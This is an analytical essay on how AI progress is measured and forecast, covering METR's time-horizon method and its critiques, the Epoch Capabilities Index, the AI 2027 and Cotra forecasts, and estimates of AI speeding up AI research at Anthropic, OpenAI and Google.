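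A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, works best when a program can check the answer, and a program can't check the choice of a research direction in this way. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

METR included only a few tasks that require judgment, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A forecaster who extrapolates from checkable tasks to AI that can run its own research will probably predict too early a date, but nobody has a growth rate for judgment that could be used to correct the forecast.

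### Equal multiples, unequal steps

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each step adds the same amount of difficulty, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the same set of answers. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, whereas Nguyen and Fithian allowed any curve in which difficulty never falls as human time increases.

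The curve they found is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model that can do a 3-minute task therefore needs little extra ability to do a 30-minute one, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 300. They repeatedly fitted the curve to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest, and it predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and it moved some of their horizon estimates outside METR's 95% intervals.

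Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these values were almost identical to METR's published time horizons, which suggests that METR's chart is a good record of ability even where the minutes are wrong. The chart is less useful for predicting when models will do month-long tasks, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line relating task length to difficulty should continue beyond 30 hours. If the line flattens again, models would reach longer tasks sooner than the trend predicts, and if it steepens, they would reach them later.

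The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well on METR's tasks overall, but less well elsewhere. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.42 between the two across 1,676 tasks. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly track the hours it takes, and whether a model succeeded. In January the METR author said he still didn't know why.

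*The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes a more basic objection. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. METR's definition avoids one version of this problem by not counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could divide them up. But neither Shannon nor Amundsen was working through a set of separate problems, so the objection still stands.

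### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on November 29, accounted for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

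An error of that kind moves every point on the chart up or down by the same amount, so the slope doesn't change. It shifts a forecast date by the time 1.2 doublings take, which is about four months at METR's latest rate and about eight months at the original one. That is much less than the two-year difference between the fastest and slowest trends in how long a hundredfold rise takes.

Two other corrections change the horizons in opposite directions. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting each failure as evidence that the task takes longer than the person spent on it raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR also found that the human times were very noisy, with only 80% of its estimated task lengths within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are likely to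 be too high, which inflates the scores of the best models. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR warned against relying on this number.

Errors that grow with task length would be worse for forecasting, because they change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the measured times for long tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, had warned in January that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

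### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear goals, automatic scoring and little outside context. METR rates each task on sixteen features that make real work messy, such as vague goals. Tadepalli reports that the average task has 3.2 of these features and that none has more than eight.

METR accepts most of this criticism. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, and later METR work found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR says readers should compare a model with a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. An experienced employee might finish a two-hour task in the suite much faster.

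According to the January note, the problem is hard to fix because companies can use any task that a program can score as a training exercise, and they train their models on huge numbers of such tasks. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would need tasks more realistic than those the companies train on. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work.

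### Outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at interpreting images. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

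Newer models still have trouble using a computer through its screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 108 computer tasks that people had timed. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than about two hours and 43 minutes. Since its success rate was below 50% even on the shortest tasks, its 50% horizon on this set would be below 45 minutes.

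If two domains improve at the same rate, a 40- to 100-fold gap between their horizons means that one lags the other by three to four years if horizons double every seven months, or by 19 to 24 months if they double every 3.6 months. A date forecast from software horizons can therefore be reasonable for software but years too early for robots. Even within one field, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) recommends treating horizons as summaries of a particular benchmark, because they depend on which people set the times and which tasks the benchmark includes.

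### A handful of tasks

*How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests. A company could raise its model's time horizon just by training on such contests.

A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon substantially. In the March note, leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

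METR answered in January that it had designed the paper to measure a trend, with as little work as would establish it. The paper's task lengths varied by a factor of about 10,000, so a few badly chosen tasks could hardly change the slope. This was a good defence in 2025, but it got weaker as the leading models moved into the part of the scale with the fewest tasks. METR admitted in the same note that the size of the task suite was becoming a problem.

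METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that the organisation had to build much longer tasks. Timing people on such tasks takes a lot of work, and a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that collecting the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years. The November update added the longer tasks, mostly without timing anyone on them.

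### Half the time, or four times in five

Few employers would want a worker who fails half the time, but AI time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported METR figures that put GPT-5's time horizon at 25 minutes for 80% success and 2 hours 17 minutes for 50%. For Opus 4.6, the horizons were about 70 minutes and 12 hours, a tenfold difference. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a forecaster who requires 80% success should add about a year to a date based on the 50% horizon.

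METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of success rate affects the horizon's length much more than its growth rate. The widening gap between these two models may also come partly from the logistic curve. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's result as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

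In METR's tests, a version of the formula with the same β for every model predicted unseen results best. This version makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for all models, so both horizons must double at the same rate.

Some work is worth handing to AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. The January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass 99% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, according to the note. A model may need human help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

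## Forecasts from benchmark indices and research speed-up, 2025 to 2026

METR extended its trend line only a few years past the data and left most of the forecasting to others. The AI Futures Project used the trend in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and have superintelligence by the end of the year.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

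AI 2027 started from METR's estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019 and every four months since 2024. It projected that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could do, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years.

The date depends on how quickly the doublings shorten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when the trend was new, had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A working year of 2,000 hours is 13 doublings longer. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction s less time than the one before, n doublings take:

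months = d × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s

| Assumed doubling time | Months for 13 doublings | 80% horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 91 | September 2032 |
| 4 months | 52 | June 2029 |
| 4 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 30 | August 2027 |
| 4 months, each doubling 15% shorter | 23 | February 2027 |

The bottom row nearly reproduces the scenario's date. The same curve reaches an infinite horizon after 27 months, in May 2027. An infinite horizon could describe an AI that can keep any project on course, since it would match people at tasks of every length. But forecasters in early 2025 had only about a year of four-month doublings, far too few to show whether the next ones would be shorter.

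In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Counting all 15 predictions equally gave an average of 75%, because seven were about compute, which had stayed closer to schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in compute and staff taken into account, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

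Comparing time horizons gives a similar result. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, up from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. The curve in the bottom row makes the same rise in eight months, so actual progress was two-thirds as fast as assumed, though METR changed some of its tasks between the two measurements.

The curve then became much more accurate. Naam converts benchmark scores into time horizons and estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, 2026, while the curve gives about 33 hours. If that conversion is right, models had almost caught up with the scenario, and it's too soon to say that its dates were too early.

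### Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the same unit to make a more cautious forecast. In January 2026, the best model measured, Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

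Seven weeks later, Cotra withdrew that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had solved, at least once, 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, which required it to double about every 3.3 months.

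METR's November update estimated that models such as GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about a working week. If that means about 40 hours in September, models passed 24 hours around the middle of the year, and the January forecast was about six months too late. That is a large error for a forecast covering less than a year, and nearly all of it comes from the growth rate. Forecasts of time horizons are the most prone to this kind of error. Those that kept the long-run trend have been too late, while those that assume ever-shorter doubling times risk being too early.

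Cotra also doubts that the unit will keep its meaning. Two people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can divide a month-long project, and most year-long projects are collections of shorter ones. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the others and complete projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project might take two months. To the extent that it does work, a forecaster who waits for a 2,000-hour horizon sets the threshold up to 25 times too high and, at a doubling every 3.6 months, the date up to 17 months too late.

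### Fifty benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't depend on timing people. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page, it combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. The underlying formula is close to the one for Elo ratings:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. Epoch AI estimates all the values together from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Most models have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks, so the index often compares two models through other models that share benchmarks with each.

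The scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and 150 after Epoch AI rescaled it. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart described this in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Over the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose by about 19 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's September estimate of 14.

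The index is easy to extrapolate, but nobody knows what score human-level AI would get. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index. A forecaster who had chosen 170 as the score of a competent office worker would have predicted human-level AI too early. Forecasts based on the index are most vulnerable to an error in this threshold, which forecasters will tend to set too low because benchmark questions are tidier than office work.

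Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index on November 4. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) identified a weakness in a post titled *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a logistic curve, a perfect score implies an infinite distance between model and benchmark, so the analyst has to replace it with a lower one. With α at 1, replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark, and replacing it with 99.9% puts the model 6.9 units above.

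### Capability without equal steps

Even a perfectly stable index might not have equal steps. Each degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property, so nobody can say whether one model was a bigger advance than another.

How much progress a benchmark gain counts for on the ECI depends on the choice of curve. On the logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% counts for nearly five times as much as going from 50% to 60%, while on a straight line the two gains count equally. Epoch AI's researchers tried both the logistic curve and a straight line cut off at the ends, and the two fitted the data almost equally well. Lewis concedes that this choice affects the details more than the overall trend.

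Time horizons are measured in hours, but treating each hour as an equal amount of ability gives absurd results. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every minute counted equally, the 426-minute gain from that one version update would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them, in which case the logarithm of the horizon may be closer to what we mean by ability.

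Lewis also questions whether AI progress sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had cited a speed-up in the ECI at about the same time as support for the faster growth in time horizons. Lewis replies that test designers introduced many mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks just as reasoning models appeared. These newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, and METR's suite may have a similar difference between its easy and hard tasks. The acceleration in both measures could therefore come partly from the tests. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, and it is also consistent with a real acceleration.

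A measure that only ranks models still supports some forecasts. It can show which of two models is better and when a model passed a fixed standard, such as an employee's performance. It can also show which developer moved through the same range of capability faster. If one company takes 18 months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another takes nine, the second is faster on any scale that keeps the ranking.

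Extrapolation requires more than a ranking, but it doesn't require a scale with equal steps in ability. Suppose the best horizon in three successive years is 1, 4 and 16 hours, and the threshold is a working month of 167 hours. A straight line on a logarithmic chart reaches the threshold in 1.7 more years. A straight line on an ordinary chart, rising by the latest annual increase of 12 hours, takes 12.6 years. The logarithmic chart is the better guide because the past data form a straight line on it, whether or not it measures ability. Lewis's argument therefore weakens a forecast date less than it weakens a claim that progress has become twice as fast.

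### How much AI speeds up AI research

Research speed-up, the newest unit, is the factor by which AI increases the pace of AI progress. If a company would need two years to reach some ability without AI's help but needs one year with it, the speed-up is 2.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is the most detailed outside attempt to measure research speed-up. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the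 true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from every developer reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. These figures compare slopes, so they assume that a one-point rise on the index represented the same gain in capability in 2026 as in 2024.

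Studying a single company avoids one false sign of acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows how this sign arises in revenue. Frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company's own growth rate did.

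METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's own statements show how little can be concluded from the data. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2 and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

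Other evidence takes more steps to convert into a research speed-up. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this makes a researcher more than twice as productive if the code is as good and as concise as before, but colleagues at METR disagree. Asking people how much faster they work is no more reliable, since METR (2026) found in its May survey work that respondents have difficulty with complex numerical questions. Experiments can instead underestimate the speed-up. In February METR (2026) reported that many developers were refusing to join its study because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably lowered the measured speed-up.

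One threshold for this unit already looks too high. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that six-month horizons would probably be enough for AI to double the pace of research at AI companies. Models would reach six months in early 2028 if horizons kept growing tenfold a year, and later if growth slowed, which the essay described as more likely. By METR's estimate, AI was already providing most of that speed-up in October 2026, when horizons were about a working week. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, so the threshold was some 25 times too high, and even early 2028 was more than a year too late.

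### From a factor of two to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), turned it into a date for the AI Futures Project. They put AI's share of the acceleration at 1.7x. That matches taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.2x if the total acceleration was 1.3x, and 2.4x if it was 3x. A project that needs two years at the old pace would take 20 months at the low speed-up, 14 months at the central one and 10 months at the high one, even if the speed-up grew no further.

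Their main threshold is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones and keep the best human team in the world. The other is AI that beats top experts at virtually every task. They reached the first threshold by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
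| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tasks at Anthropic keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the ECI keeps adding more speed-up than the last | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 |

Research taste means judgment about which experiments are worth running. Everyone in the group now thinks the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that the expert-beating AI will exist before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

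The methods agree partly because most rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in either would shift several dates together. The February date also rests on a small share of runs, because even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, fewer than 4% reached a speed-up of 1.7x by November 2026. A result that surprising might mean that progress is very fast or that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. The dates became later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May.

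In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's November findings that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training and did poorly at designing evaluations. Research speed-up is therefore most open to an error in the conversion. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, and if judgment improves more slowly than performance on those tasks, a date based on them will be too early.

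### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam tested the conversion from ECI scores to time horizons by comparing its estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on tasks their own researchers give to their models. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*'s curve was over 110 times too high for both companies.

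For the best model available on September 1, the gap was 133-fold for OpenAI and 177-fold for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives company horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals 18 months of growth and a 133-fold gap about two years. A forecaster who accepted all of Naam's ratios would move a 2027 date to 2028 or 2029, or later still if growth on real work is also slower, as Naam says it is, at least for OpenAI between June and October.

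If the ECI is a poor guide to time horizons, part of the gap comes from Naam's conversion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rougher check that doesn't use the index. In its November data, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. That puts their 50% horizon at roughly two and a half hours, about a sixteenth of the working week in METR's update. Most of the disagreement therefore remains at 50% success, although it is smaller than at 80%.

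Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. Its lead would have to be about 18 months to explain a 33-fold gap, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI. A lead that large could exist only in unreleased models, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

Impossible tasks are a better explanation. Researchers may ask an agent for something that can't be done or leave out information it needs. If 15% of requests are like this, the agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If its success falls with task length about as gradually as Opus 4.6's did in METR's tests, this alone would cut its 80% horizon to a tenth, but its 50% horizon by less than half. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. If it is large, a forecast based on the 80% figures would understate present ability and give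 too late a date.

A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for running finished models. In a September post, OpenAI warned that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in its data needed a person to step in, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

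OpenAI's figures give less support to Naam's claim about slow growth. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Given the usual slopes of METR's curves, this corresponds to a horizon that doubles every 2.8 to 4.6 months, a range that includes METR's own figure of 3.6. Researchers may have changed what they asked for over those seven months, and Naam measured a shorter period at a higher success rate. But on these tasks, the company's agents performed far below the benchmark forecasts while improving at about the forecast rate.
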